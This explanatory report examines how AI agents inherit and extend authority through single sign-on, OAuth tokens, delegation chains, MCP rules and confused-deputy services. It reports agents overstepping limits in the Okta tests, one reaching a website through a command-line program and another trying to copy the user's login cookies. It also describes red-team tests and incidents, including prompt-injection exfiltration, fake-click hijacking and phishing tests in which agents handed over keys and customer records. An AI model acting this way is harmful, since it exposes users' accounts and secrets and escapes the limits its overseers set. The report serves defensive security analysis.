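Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested how a user could lock out an intruder who had used the user's Facebook account to enter other services. They logged out of Facebook and the service, changed both passwords, withdrew the service's permission at Facebook, and ended the service's active sessions where it allowed this. Only ten of the 95 services had any way to manage active sessions. At 71 services (74.7%), none of the remedies locked the intruder out.

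These results come from 2018 and cover popular services that accepted Facebook logins. The 2022 audit was broader. At 470 sites, the researchers could tell from the page whether the site's own cookie still kept them logged in. They withdrew each site's permission at Facebook and checked the cookies every day for ten days. Eight sites (1.7%) logged them out in response. Another 60 sessions ended because the cookies expired anyway. At 318 sites (67%), the session still worked on the tenth day.

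In a separate test without revocation, 48% of sites still accepted their cookies 40 days after login. The researchers also repeated their revocation and account-merging tests by hand at 50 sites that accept Google logins and 50 that accept Apple logins. The results matched those for Facebook in 99% of cases, so the problem seems to lie mostly with the relying parties.

Logging out of only the relying party has the opposite weakness. Y-Security's *Testing for Logout Functionality* (2026), a guide for website testers, notes that ending an application's session does not end the session at the identity provider, which may let the user straight back in. If Ruth logs out of the code host before starting her agent but stays logged in to Google, the agent may need only one click to return.

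### An agent in a logged-in browser

A browser agent's effective authority therefore extends beyond the sites where Ruth is currently logged in. It may include sites she has logged out of, sites where she normally uses a password, and sites that let her log in with one of her other accounts. It can also include services she has never joined. Ghasemisharif and colleagues could use the Facebook session alone to open accounts in the user's name at most of the 95 services.

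An agent could do this for an innocent reason. If it is asked to download a report and the page requires an account, it might click "Sign in with Google" and agree to share Ruth's name and email address. Google's consent screen is meant to confirm that Ruth agrees, but if the agent clicks the button for her, Google can tell only that something in her browser agreed.

None of these experiments used an AI agent, but they are relevant to what one could do because the researchers, like an agent, had a working session and no password. Safeguards that Google and others build into their browser agents may block some of these actions, but most relying parties add no check of their own.

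A fresh login would be such a check. If the code host required Ruth's passkey each time, an agent without access to the passkey would have to stop and ask her. If Ruth only uses her passkey once in the morning to log in to Google, the agent doesn't have to ask, because it starts from the session she has already opened.

Ruth can also avoid the problem by giving the agent a browser that is signed in only to the shop, not to Google. The agent then has the shop account and whatever that account can open. In this case, a separate password may be safer than single sign-on.

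Taking access away is harder when the browser runs on someone else's machine. If the agent works in Ruth's own browser, the cookies stay on her computer, and turning off the agent normally ends its use of them. A remote browser keeps the cookies on the vendor's machine. The shop's session may keep working there after she changes her Google password, so she also has to clear the remote browser's data or end the session at the shop.

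### The case for single sign-on

Without single sign-on, people have to manage dozens of passwords, and many choose weak ones or reuse them. *ExPrESSO* (2025) gives this as a main reason for single sign-on, and adds that sites no longer need to protect large password databases. Ghasemisharif and colleagues argue in the 2022 audit that a small site that relies on Google or Facebook benefits from security staff it could not afford.

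A user can also concentrate on protecting one account. If Ruth puts a passkey on her Google account, she strengthens the login at every site she enters through Google, including sites that don't support passkeys. If she closes or locks the Google account, new logins through it stop everywhere. With separate passwords, she would have to visit each site in turn.

Single sign-on creates a single point of failure. The 2022 audit describes an attack on Facebook in which intruders stole the login tokens of 50 million users. Criminals ran a phishing campaign against single sign-on accounts as recently as January 2026. *ExPrESSO* also identifies a privacy problem, since the identity provider can see which sites a person uses and when.

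Single sign-on may concentrate risk less than it seems to for someone like Ruth. Her Google account already contains the inbox that can reset most of her passwords, so anyone who takes it over could get into those accounts even if she didn't sign in to them with Google. One well-protected account is also probably safer from thieves than dozens of reused passwords. This argument is weaker for an agent in a browser where she is already logged in, because the agent doesn't have to get past the login.

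### Ending every session at once

In 2018, Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed a remedy called single sign-off. When a site registers with an identity provider, it would also supply a web address for revocation notices. If Ruth thinks someone has misused her account, she would start the process at Google, change her password and confirm with her second factor if she has one. Google would then end its own sessions and send a signed notice to every site she has entered through Google.

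Each site checks the signature, ends her sessions on every device and cancels the related tokens. To return, she must sign in through Google again and, if the site uses passwords, choose a new one. A site that is also an identity provider sends notices to its own relying parties. In Ruth's case, the code host would notify the cloud provider, so the revocation would follow the same path as the access. The researchers published this as a design and left building it for later.

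Jones and Bradley proposed a similar method, called back-channel logout, at about the same time. It also sends a signed message from the identity provider's server to the site's server, but it lets the provider choose which sessions to end. Their draft advised against cancelling refresh tokens issued for offline use. Ghasemisharif and colleagues objected that an intruder could keep access through such a token, and that every option gives developers another chance to make a mistake. This exception matters for agents because an assistant that works while Ruth is away probably depends on a refresh token, so it could stay connected even after she logs out everywhere.

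SAML, an older standard common in large organisations, offers central logout through a feature called Single Logout, which Ghasemisharif and colleagues describe as hard to implement and easily broken. Even when it works, it can annoy the people it protects. A support note from OneLogin, an identity provider, deals with customers who were logged out too early. One application sent a logout request whenever its own session timed out, and OneLogin passed the request on to the other applications. The note describes this as expected behaviour. A company that gets enough such complaints has a reason to turn the feature off.

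Newer standards let systems share information about security events and leave each site to decide how to respond. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains OpenID Connect, approved three final specifications. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, and the third, RISC, covers events that affect a whole account, such as a takeover. If Google learned that someone had stolen Ruth's account, it could tell the code host at once, and the code host could end her session without waiting for the cookie to expire.

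New OpenID standards give companies a common format for sending security updates after the initial login. According to IT Brief Australia's *OpenID launches first global standards for real-time security alerts* (2025), systems that relied on an identity provider previously could not send these updates, which could leave sessions exposed for days or weeks. This slightly overstates the change, because logout messages could already carry one kind of update, but the new standards cover many more events.

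Adoption has begun among companies that make or run corporate identity systems. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that several implementers demonstrated their systems working together at a conference that October. Biometric Update's *New FIDO white paper champions Shared Signals in digital identity security* describes a paper supporting the framework, written by experts from Microsoft, Yubico, HYPR, Netflix and Okta. The demonstrations show that the products can exchange signals, but not that an ordinary online shop acts on them.

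The standards work is also unfinished. A profile meant to make different CAEP products work together went out for public review in July 2026. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records that the working group decided in September to make changes and restart the review. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require identity providers and relying parties to agree on terms if they share signals, but do not require them to share any.

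Even a finished standard would work only if relying parties acted on the message. Facebook already offered sites software that could check whether a user's token was still valid. In the 2022 revocation test, 196 of the 470 sites had started this software on their pages, but hardly any of those 196 logged the user out.

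## What delegated tokens allow and how they are passed on

Ruth connects her assistant to Gmail through OAuth. This works much like the login at her code host, but the consent screen describes the scopes the assistant requests for her mail. If she agrees, the assistant's server receives its own access token and often a refresh token, so the assistant no longer needs her browser or her Google session.

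After that, the assistant attaches the access token to every request it sends to Gmail. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the operation. It doesn't check why the assistant is requesting a particular message or what happens to the text afterwards.

### What a mail scope covers

The descriptions in this table come from Google's developer guide. The last column follows from those descriptions and covers the messages that account recovery depends on.

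| Scope | Google's description | Google's category | Access to reset messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.labels | "See and edit your email labels" | Non-sensitive | No |
| gmail.send | "Send email on your behalf" | Sensitive | No |
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers, "but not the email body" | Restricted | Headers only |
| gmail.readonly | "View your email messages and settings" | Restricted | Yes |
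| gmail.modify | "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account" | Restricted | Yes |

Each description is accurate but covers only the mailbox. In the notation used for password resets, the gmail.readonly scope gives the assistant E, the ability to read Ruth's email. Whether E is enough to open her shop account depends on the shop's rules, which Google doesn't set and couldn't list on a consent screen.

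None of the Gmail scopes separates login codes and reset links from other mail. An assistant that only told Ruth which senders were waiting for a reply could work with gmail.metadata, which would keep most reset links away from it, although it could still see a code in a subject line because the subject is a header. An assistant that drafts replies has to read message bodies. Google also offers scopes for Gmail add-ons that permit reading only while the user is interacting with the add-on, but they don't restrict which kinds of mail it can read.

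Google categorizes scopes by how much of a user's Google data they expose. Developers who want a restricted scope face a stricter review, as well as a security assessment if they store the data on servers or transmit it through them. The review may keep out dishonest or careless companies, but it doesn't change what an approved assistant's token can access.

### How long the access lasts

An access token often expires within an hour. This limits the damage if somebody copies the token from a log, but it restricts the assistant much less, because the assistant can use its refresh token to get another one. For Ruth, the more important limit is when the refresh token stops working.

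OAuth lets a user remove one program and leave the rest connected, but changing the password may no longer disconnect any of them. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing*, a notice from 1 September 2026, warns that changing the password does not end a malicious program's access. The victim has to remove the program in the account's security settings. The FBI presents this as a general rule, but providers decide when to cancel their own tokens, and some may do so when the password changes. Removing the program is safer either way.

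In consent phishing, a criminal registers a program with a real provider and tricks people into approving it on the provider's real consent screen. According to the FBI, attackers have been writing to prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances since late 2025, posing as government officials, journalists or other public figures. In earlier campaigns, they posed as event organisers. Their messages included a link that seemed to lead to a shared file or an invitation. Anyone who followed it and clicked "Allow" gave the attacker's program access to their account, which could include permission to read and send mail.

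A passkey on the account does not prevent this, because the victim logs in to the real provider and the attacker never needs the password or the second factor. The consent screen may describe the requested operations correctly, but the victim still has to judge who is requesting them. The FBI recommends checking the sender's identity independently and approving only trusted applications. Its notice does not include the number of victims.

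Attackers also steal tokens from programs that users approved for good reasons. *AI Identity* describes two defences. DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key that the program must use to sign each request, so a copied token is useless without the key. A token vault keeps the token and gives the agent only a reference to it. Both make theft harder, but neither changes the agent's own authority. If hostile text steers Ruth's assistant, the assistant can still sign requests or call the vault.

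### Acting as the user or on the user's behalf

A delegation chain begins when an agent passes on part of its work. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to claim a refund for a cancelled flight. The assistant gives the job to a refund agent that another company runs, and the refund agent uses a separate tool to extract details from receipts. The refund agent and the tool both need some of Ruth's mail.

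The simplest solution is for the assistant to hand over its own token, but the mail service then cannot reliably identify which program is making a request.

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When a program impersonates a user, services cannot tell the program from the user within the rights that the token covers. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token can name both parties. In a common token format, the "sub" (subject) field identifies the user and the "act" (actor) field identifies the program.

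An impersonation token can still be narrow. It might allow only one operation, work only once, and expire after a few minutes. The advantage of delegation is that the token also identifies the agent to the service. If a strange message goes out from Ruth's account, the log can show that the refund agent sent it. The service could also set rules for agents, such as barring them from deleting mail.

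Agents still often impersonate their users. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that services often record an agent's request as if the user had made it, and recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens that name both. Browser agents are especially difficult because they click the same buttons as the user and bypass the controls that services apply to tokens. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, cited in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, which can hide both the agent that acted and the user it acted for.

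### How a token exchange works

A program that wants to pass on authority properly can ask for a new token. Under the standard that Jones and colleagues wrote, the exchange has three steps:

1. The program sends the authorisation server (the system that issues tokens) a token that represents the user. It may add a second token that represents the program that will act for her.
2. It may also list the services where it intends to use the new token and the scopes it wants there.
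3. The server checks the tokens against its own policy and either issues a new token or refuses.

In the standard's example, a public-facing server receives a user's token and exchanges it for one that is intended for a single back-end service and lasts one minute. A thief could do less with the new token than with the original. The standard allows such restrictions but does not require them, since the requested scope, the target service and the actor's token are all optional.

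Limiting a token to particular services is called audience restriction. A token for Ruth's calendar should then be useless at her mail service, provided the mail service checks. A request can list several services and several scopes, and this can ask for more than the program needs. As Jones and colleagues explain, the requested rights are every combination of the two lists. If S is the set of scopes and T the set of target services, the requested rights R are:

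R = S × T

Suppose the refund agent needs to read mail and write to the calendar. If it makes a single request with S = {read, write} and T = {mail, calendar}, it asks for four rights, including permission to write mail and read the calendar. With two separate requests, it would ask for only the two it needs. The server may grant less than the program requests, but Jones and colleagues still advise care in how much a program requests, especially the number of services.

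They also warn about servers that let a program exchange tokens without proving its own identity. Anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others and use them to access several services.

### Recording a chain does not narrow it

The standard allows "act" fields to be nested, with the current actor on the outside and earlier ones within. After two exchanges, the receipt tool's token could list Ruth, the receipt tool, the refund agent and the assistant. The earlier actors are included only for information, and the receiving service is meant to base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields, such as the user and the scope. Adding a name to the chain therefore does not reduce what the token permits.

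The table shows two ways the same chain could turn out.

| Token held by | Actors named in the token | Scope if servers only record the chain | Scope if servers also narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant | Read and send mail | Read and send mail |
| Refund agent | Refund agent, assistant | Read and send mail | Read mail |
| Receipt tool | Receipt tool, refund agent, assistant | Read and send mail | Read messages from one airline |

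Someone investigating a problem would find the same history in both cases. But if the servers only record the chain, a tool meant to read airline receipts can also read Ruth's reset messages and send mail in her name.

Attenuation requires a separate check at each exchange. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the permissions at the three steps, the server has to enforce:

S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁

Each set of permissions has to fit inside the one before it. *AI Identity* points out that this is difficult to enforce because services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. A server cannot easily determine whether one company's "files.read" is narrower than another company's "documents.basic". Some newer token formats let the holder add restrictions without asking the issuer, but the receiving service still has to be able to interpret them.

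Attenuation also limits permissions more reliably than it limits authority. "Read mail" is narrower than "read and send mail", but it still lets an agent read the reset messages. Even with a correctly narrowed token, the refund agent could get into Ruth's shop account if it also had a way to enter the code.

Permission to read messages from one airline, the last entry in the table, would solve most of this problem, but Gmail has no such scope. An extension to OAuth called rich authorisation requests lets a program ask for something that specific. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe these requests as adding structured details about a particular transaction. In Ruth's case, the details could include the airline, the dates and the number of messages. An ordinary scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify the purpose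 of the access, the documents the task requires or who may receive them, and it doesn't end when the task does.

The mail service would have to support and enforce these details. Someone would also have to translate "get my money back" into the right list of messages and operations. Surapani and colleagues regard this translation as the unsolved part. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one of the messages contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. A complete record of the chain would help explain the payment afterwards but would not have prevented it.

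The record itself may be incomplete. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent actors across different types of token. *AI Identity* finds that, by the third or fourth step, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action.

Cancelling access along a chain is difficult for a similar reason. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange does not tightly link the new token to the old one, so cancelling the old one does not necessarily cancel the new one. If Ruth removes the assistant, the refund agent's token may keep working until it expires. Servers don't usually issue a refresh token in an exchange, which limits how long access lasts after cancellation, but they can issue one for work that continues while the user is away.

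South calls revocation in delegation chains a largely unsolved problem and suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. A token that allows only five reads, for example, limits the damage if it is revoked late. This protects an inbox less well, since one read may be enough to get a reset code.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. A tool that follows the standard runs as an MCP server, and the application that calls it is the client.

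Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current rules, which took effect in July. Authorisation is optional, but servers that clients reach over the web should follow the OAuth-based rules if they support it. Servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine should take their credentials from the local environment instead. Coding agents often work this way, so the rules on scopes and audiences leave out much of what these agents can reach.

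Where the rules do apply, they strictly limit where a token can go. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the server calls another service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token and not pass on the client's. A mail tool that receives a token from Ruth's assistant therefore must not forward it to her file storage. But the tool may have its own credentials for the storage service, and those could be broader than anything Ruth gave the assistant. South notes that the MCP rules cover only the connection between client and server, and developers often build the next connection in their own way.

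The rules are looser about how much a token permits. Clients should request only the scopes they need, but those scopes accumulate. If a server refuses a request because a scope is missing, a client acting for a user should normally ask for a new token that combines the scopes it requested before with the ones it now needs:

S_new = S_old ∪ S_needed

This keeps the agent from losing permissions it needs for other operations. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks can take a long time and require more privileges as new information comes in. But by the end of a long task, a token may include every permission the agent needed at any point. Surapani and colleagues warn that a permission appropriate at a task's first step may no longer be appropriate at the fiftieth, even if the token hasn't expired.

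*AI Identity* criticises MCP because an agent that logs in to a server gains access to every tool on it. This is fair for some servers but too strong for the current rules, which give servers the option of requiring different scopes for different operations. *AI Identity* also dates MCP's support for OAuth to January 2026, although Model Context Protocol (2025) already included OAuth rules in its March 2025 version.

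One of several smaller changes in the July revision requires clients to check which authorisation server answered their request, when the answer identifies it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This protects against a malicious server that tries to obtain a code or token meant for another server. The check matters more for agents than for most programs because one client may connect to many servers, and its user may know little about some of them.

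### Whether OAuth can be adapted to agents

South is fairly optimistic about OAuth. He says it works well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation and the user is present, but less well when agents cross between organisations, run for hours unattended or serve several people at once. His remedies mostly extend existing standards, and include on-behalf-of tokens, token exchange and CIBA. With CIBA, an agent asks the identity provider for permission, and the provider sends the request to the user's phone. The agent can continue with other work while it waits.

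*AI Identity* argues that identity systems for agents must be designed "from first principles" rather than extended from those made for people, because anyone with the files can copy an agent, the same input can produce different behaviour, and agents often keep no memory between tasks. It also doubts that CIBA can keep up with agents that make requests much faster than people can read them. South accepts that people facing thousands of requests will approve them by reflex. He suggests that users set policies in advance and approve only unusual requests individually.

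The case for starting again is stronger for identity than for authorisation. A token cannot show whether an agent will follow Ruth's instructions, but OAuth never offered that assurance for ordinary programs either. A mail service can refuse to send a message when the token is read-only, regardless of how many copies of the agent exist or how unpredictable they are. *AI Identity* accepts that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well. It rates OAuth "Partial" and rates SAML, the older single sign-on standard, as a failure. It finds real gaps in longer chains, but developers could add several of its proposed remedies to OAuth, including narrowing the permission at each step.

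Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, also start from OAuth, but they think the main difficulty is deciding whether a particular action belongs to the task the user had in mind, which a better token format would not settle. They want a control outside the model to check every tool call before it happens, taking account of the user's task, the delegation chain and what the agent has already done. They acknowledge that few sources support the emerging consensus on longer chains and that most of the proposals are at an early stage.

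They also suggest matching the check to the risk. An agent could carry out low-risk reads with a narrow token and a log, while the receiving service would check medium-risk operations more closely. The user would give fresh approval for each payment, deletion or message to an outsider. This would reduce the number of prompts, but the system would have to rate the risk of each read by what the material gives access to. Reading Ruth's inbox, for example, is not low-risk if a message contains a reset link for her cloud servers.

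## How an agent gains reach through services that act for it

Ruth's tokens limit what her assistant can do directly, but not what other programs will do at its request. Suppose her shop has an AI support agent that can change the email address on any customer's account. Her assistant has no permission to edit accounts there, but it can send messages in the support chat. Whether it can get Ruth's email address changed, or a stranger's, depends on what the support agent checks before acting.

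### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

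The operating system had checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, and it was. Hardy concluded that the compiler had permissions from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and couldn't keep them separate. He proposed that the customer supply the permission together with the file, much as the Unix shell does when it opens files for the "cat" command. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file would then have had no permission to supply for it.

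The general form needs only a requester with few permissions and a program with more that will act on the request. Let P be the operations the requester may perform directly, and W the operations the other program will perform when this requester asks. The requester's authority A includes both:

P ∪ W ⊆ A

The other program's authority sets the upper limit on W. The program's checks determine how much of that authority a particular requester gets, and if it checks nothing, the requester gets all of it.

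An AI agent can be the requester or the deputy. Ruth's assistant is the requester when it uses the shop's support chat, and the deputy when a stranger's email gets it to forward her mail. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example of the second kind, which the security company Manifold found in Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. The agent started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. Better judgement in the model would probably not have helped much, because the fake click looked like an ordinary request from the user.

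### Tools that have their own credentials

Many tools log in to the service behind them with their own credentials. The service then checks the tool's permissions, which can be much broader than the requester's.

Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building customer service chatbots, had several flaws of this kind. *TRA-2025-48*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes chatbot tools that ran under a platform account with broad permissions across Google Cloud. Someone who could edit those tools could use the account to run cloud programs they had no permission to run. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) records a related flaw in chatbots' connections to outside services. Someone with permission to edit these connections for one chatbot could gain access to resources across the whole project, Google Cloud's grouping of a customer's systems. Google fixed that flaw in February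 2025.

A later flaw let control of one chatbot extend to others. Dialogflow lets developers add Python code to a chatbot. *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), by the data security vendor Varonis, explains that Google ran this code in an environment shared by all of a project's chatbots that used the feature. Code from one chatbot could alter the system files that handled the others' code, so permission to edit one chatbot was enough to read the others' conversations and control their replies. An intruder could have made a company's real chatbot ask customers for their passwords, which would have extended the intruder's authority further.

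An administrator could have restricted the editing permission to a single chatbot and reasonably believed that it worked. Customers could not see the shared environment, so even a complete list of their own permissions would not have shown the connection.

Varonis tested the flaw only in its own Google Cloud environment and reported it in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June. A Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that the company had "fully mitigated" the issue and knew of no customer compromise. Varonis also found no evidence of attacks. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the flaw did not involve the model, so a safer model would not have prevented it.

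### When the deputy does not know who is asking

ServiceNow makes software that large companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found two weaknesses in how ServiceNow's chat system identified people. External chatbots connected with a secret that was the same for every customer, and the system then linked a conversation to an employee's account using only an email address. An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator without a password or second factor.

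These kinds of mistakes are old. An email address identifies an account but doesn't prove who typed it. ServiceNow's AI agents made the consequences worse because they could do privileged work for whoever the system believed was making the request. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) reports that, according to AppOmni, an attacker could use the agents to create new accounts as a way back in.

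ServiceNow issued updates and advised customers to install them. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, lists exploitation as "none". TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't* notes that the record is worded more cautiously than AppOmni's account, since it mentions only impersonating a user and doing what that user is entitled to do. The two descriptions are compatible, because an attacker who impersonates an administrator gains the administrator's broad permissions. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* quotes AppOmni's statement that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected products. That figure doesn't show how many had the vulnerable versions.

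A similar failure at Meta did real damage. Meta had let an AI support assistant help people locked out of Instagram reset their passwords. On 1 June 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for misusing the assistant had begun to spread on Telegram the day before. Intruders had posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official.

Reports of what the assistant did differ slightly. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, hackers said they had asked the assistant to change the email address on the target's account. In a letter to Maine's attorney general, quoted in Muncaster (2026), *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, Meta said instead that the system sent a password reset link to an address unconnected to the account. Meta blamed a bug in "a separate code path",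 which failed to compare that address with the one on file. In both versions, nobody checked that the requester owned the account. The intruders could use their own inbox, without the access to the owner's inbox that an ordinary emailed reset requires.

In its filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people and dated it to 17 April, just over six weeks before the company discovered it. A New York Times story based partly on internal Meta documents, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), gives a total of about 34,000 affected accounts. Intruders got into about 20,000 of these, which fits the filing, and took over the usernames of more than 3,500.

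The intruders could read private messages. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports, citing the notice, that the intruders could also take over linked accounts. They could not get into accounts with two-factor login, because the reset replaced only the password.

Meta's spokesperson told the Times that some internal checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, put more of the blame on the assistant. He told Krebs on Security that AI support bots are as eager to help and as easy to trick as human support staff.

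Meta's explanation of the main fault is probably right, although the company has an interest in defending its assistant. The assistant could not tell from a conversation who owned an email address, but the account database had that information, and the code that sent the link should have checked it. An ordinary web form with the same bug would also have sent links to the wrong people. AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* makes the same argument with a simplified program of its own, but adds that an agent makes this kind of flaw easier to trigger because anyone can ask in plain language. Meta was still responsible for connecting a chat assistant to password resets without making sure the check worked.

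According to Muncaster, Meta disabled the support tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links. It also promised to repair the check before restoring the tool and to review similar recovery systems. The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw describe a narrower response, in which Meta paused one password experiment and left all its other products on. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers were still happening a day after Meta said it had solved the problem.

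Removing such agents altogether would also lose their benefits. Meta said its automated support had increased by 30% the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts in the previous year.

AI Village describes three ways to keep the agent but limit its authority. In the simplest, the agent can only start the normal recovery process, and the owner has to finish it through an address already on file. In the second, the agent can call the tool that changes an account, but the tool does nothing without a confirmation code sent to that address. The third, which AI Village prefers, is a separate policy program that checks every request from the agent before a tool acts on it.

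All three can still go wrong. A stranger might make the agent send the owner repeated verification emails. A policy program might check that the requester owns one account while the tool changes a different one.

These designs would protect Ruth's shop account from strangers, but not necessarily from her own assistant, because the shop would send the confirmation code to her registered email address and the assistant reads that inbox.

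### Agents that act for several people

An agent can also give away access when everyone involved is honest. Okta, which sells identity systems, retells an OpenID Foundation example in which a chief financial officer uses her own credentials to connect an agent to a Slack channel. A junior analyst in the channel asks about the compensation budget. The agent opens the salary files and posts the answer, and everyone in the channel learns what the chief executive earns. The file service checked whether the financial officer could read the files, but nothing checked who would see the agent's answer.

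Okta's solution is to work out what the agent may retrieve from the permissions of everyone who will see the result. If P₁ to Pₙ are the files that each of the n people in the channel may read, the agent may use only the files in R:

R = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

The agent would then never open the salary files for a question asked in that channel, so the financial officer would have to ask about salaries privately. The method also depends on accurate permission records, as Okta acknowledges. Okta sells products for this purpose, but the reasoning holds whichever company's products an organisation uses.

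An agent's answer can also go to a program that acts on it. Okta describes a July 2025 flaw that Johann Rehberger discovered in Anthropic's tool server for Slack. Hostile text could lead an agent to put private data in a link, and Slack's preview feature would visit the link and deliver the data to the attacker. The agent was a deputy with access to the data, and the preview feature was a second deputy with a way to send it out. Anthropic archived the server instead of patching it.

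The requester may also be another agent, as in Surapani and colleagues' invoice example, where the finance agent was the deputy. Correct checks between neighbouring agents are not enough if none of them establishes who made the original request. In the ServiceNow case, the requester was misidentified at the first step, so the later checks could all have been done correctly but for the wrong person.

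### Secrets in mail and documents

An agent that can read may not need a deputy at all. People send each other passwords, server keys and recovery codes, and the messages stay in their inboxes for years. Suppose a colleague once emailed Ruth a key to her cloud servers. Write E for the ability to read her email, K for the key and C for access to the cloud servers:

K ⇐ E and C ⇐ K, so C ⇐ E

This holds even if the cloud provider never resets a password by email. A second factor on Ruth's login may not help either, since keys made for programs usually work without one. A reset code expires soon after it is sent, but a key in an old message works until it expires or somebody cancels it. Shared documents and support tickets can also expose keys, and thieves have searched stolen customer records for keys to other systems.

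Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) tested what an agent might do with such material. The researchers built an email agent called Pinchy on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and connected it to a Gmail inbox. They filled the inbox with invented but realistic data, including cloud keys, customer records and conversations between colleagues. The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* adds that Pinchy also had browser tools and access to Google's workplace services.

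Varonis ran the agent on two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It also used two sets of instructions, a generic set for office work and a strict set that told the agent to watch for phishing and verify identities. The agent received four kinds of message.

| Message to the agent | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for server credentials, supposedly from the team lead | Sent cloud keys, database passwords and server logins | Also sent them |
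| Casual request for the week's customer data | Sent records of 247 customers | Also sent them |
| Gift card offer with a malicious link | Opened the page and entered made-up details, then recognised the fraud | Blocked it |
| Request to approve a malicious app through Google's consent screen | Investigated the app and stopped | Also stopped |

The agent was good at recognising suspicious websites but not at questioning a plausible colleague. The request for credentials, supposedly from the team lead, came from an outside Gmail account rather than the team lead's work address. Even with strict instructions, the agent put the supposed emergency ahead of checking the sender. GPT-5.4 was more cautious than Gemini about entering data on outside sites, but a supposed colleague could deceive both models.

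Okta's researchers also tested OpenClaw. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports that results from April varied widely with the model and the request. The worst came from a small model without the usual safety training. When asked to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business, it entered all its stored passwords and keys in the email field, though no one had asked for them. Another agent gave out a refresh token for a test Gmail account when asked, then warned that the user should revoke it. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models often, but not always, noticed suspicious requests and refused them.

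In one of the Claude tests, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the chat account that the user controlled the agent through. The agent disclosed a token after a series of requests. The failure was due partly to the model's judgement and partly to the chat channel, which gave the agent no good way to tell the attacker from the user.

Some agents also went beyond the tools they were given. One had no browser tool but reached a website through a command-line program. Another accepted a suggestion to copy login cookies from the user's browser into its own browser, but the attempt failed. An agent that can freely run commands on a machine may therefore be able to do more than its list of official tools suggests.

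Varonis and Okta both sell products that address the problems they found. Neither published success rates over repeated runs. Varonis chose what went into the inbox, and Okta sometimes assumed that an attacker already controlled part of the system. The tests show that these failures can happen, but not how likely a current agent is to send out Ruth's keys.

### Different remedies for failed checks and poor judgement

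The flaws at Google, ServiceNow and Meta each came from a specific problem in ordinary software. To fix them, Google had to separate one chatbot's code from another's, ServiceNow had to demand better proof of identity, and Meta had to compare two email addresses. Engineers can test repairs like these, and the repairs work no matter which model runs the agent or how persuasive a request is.

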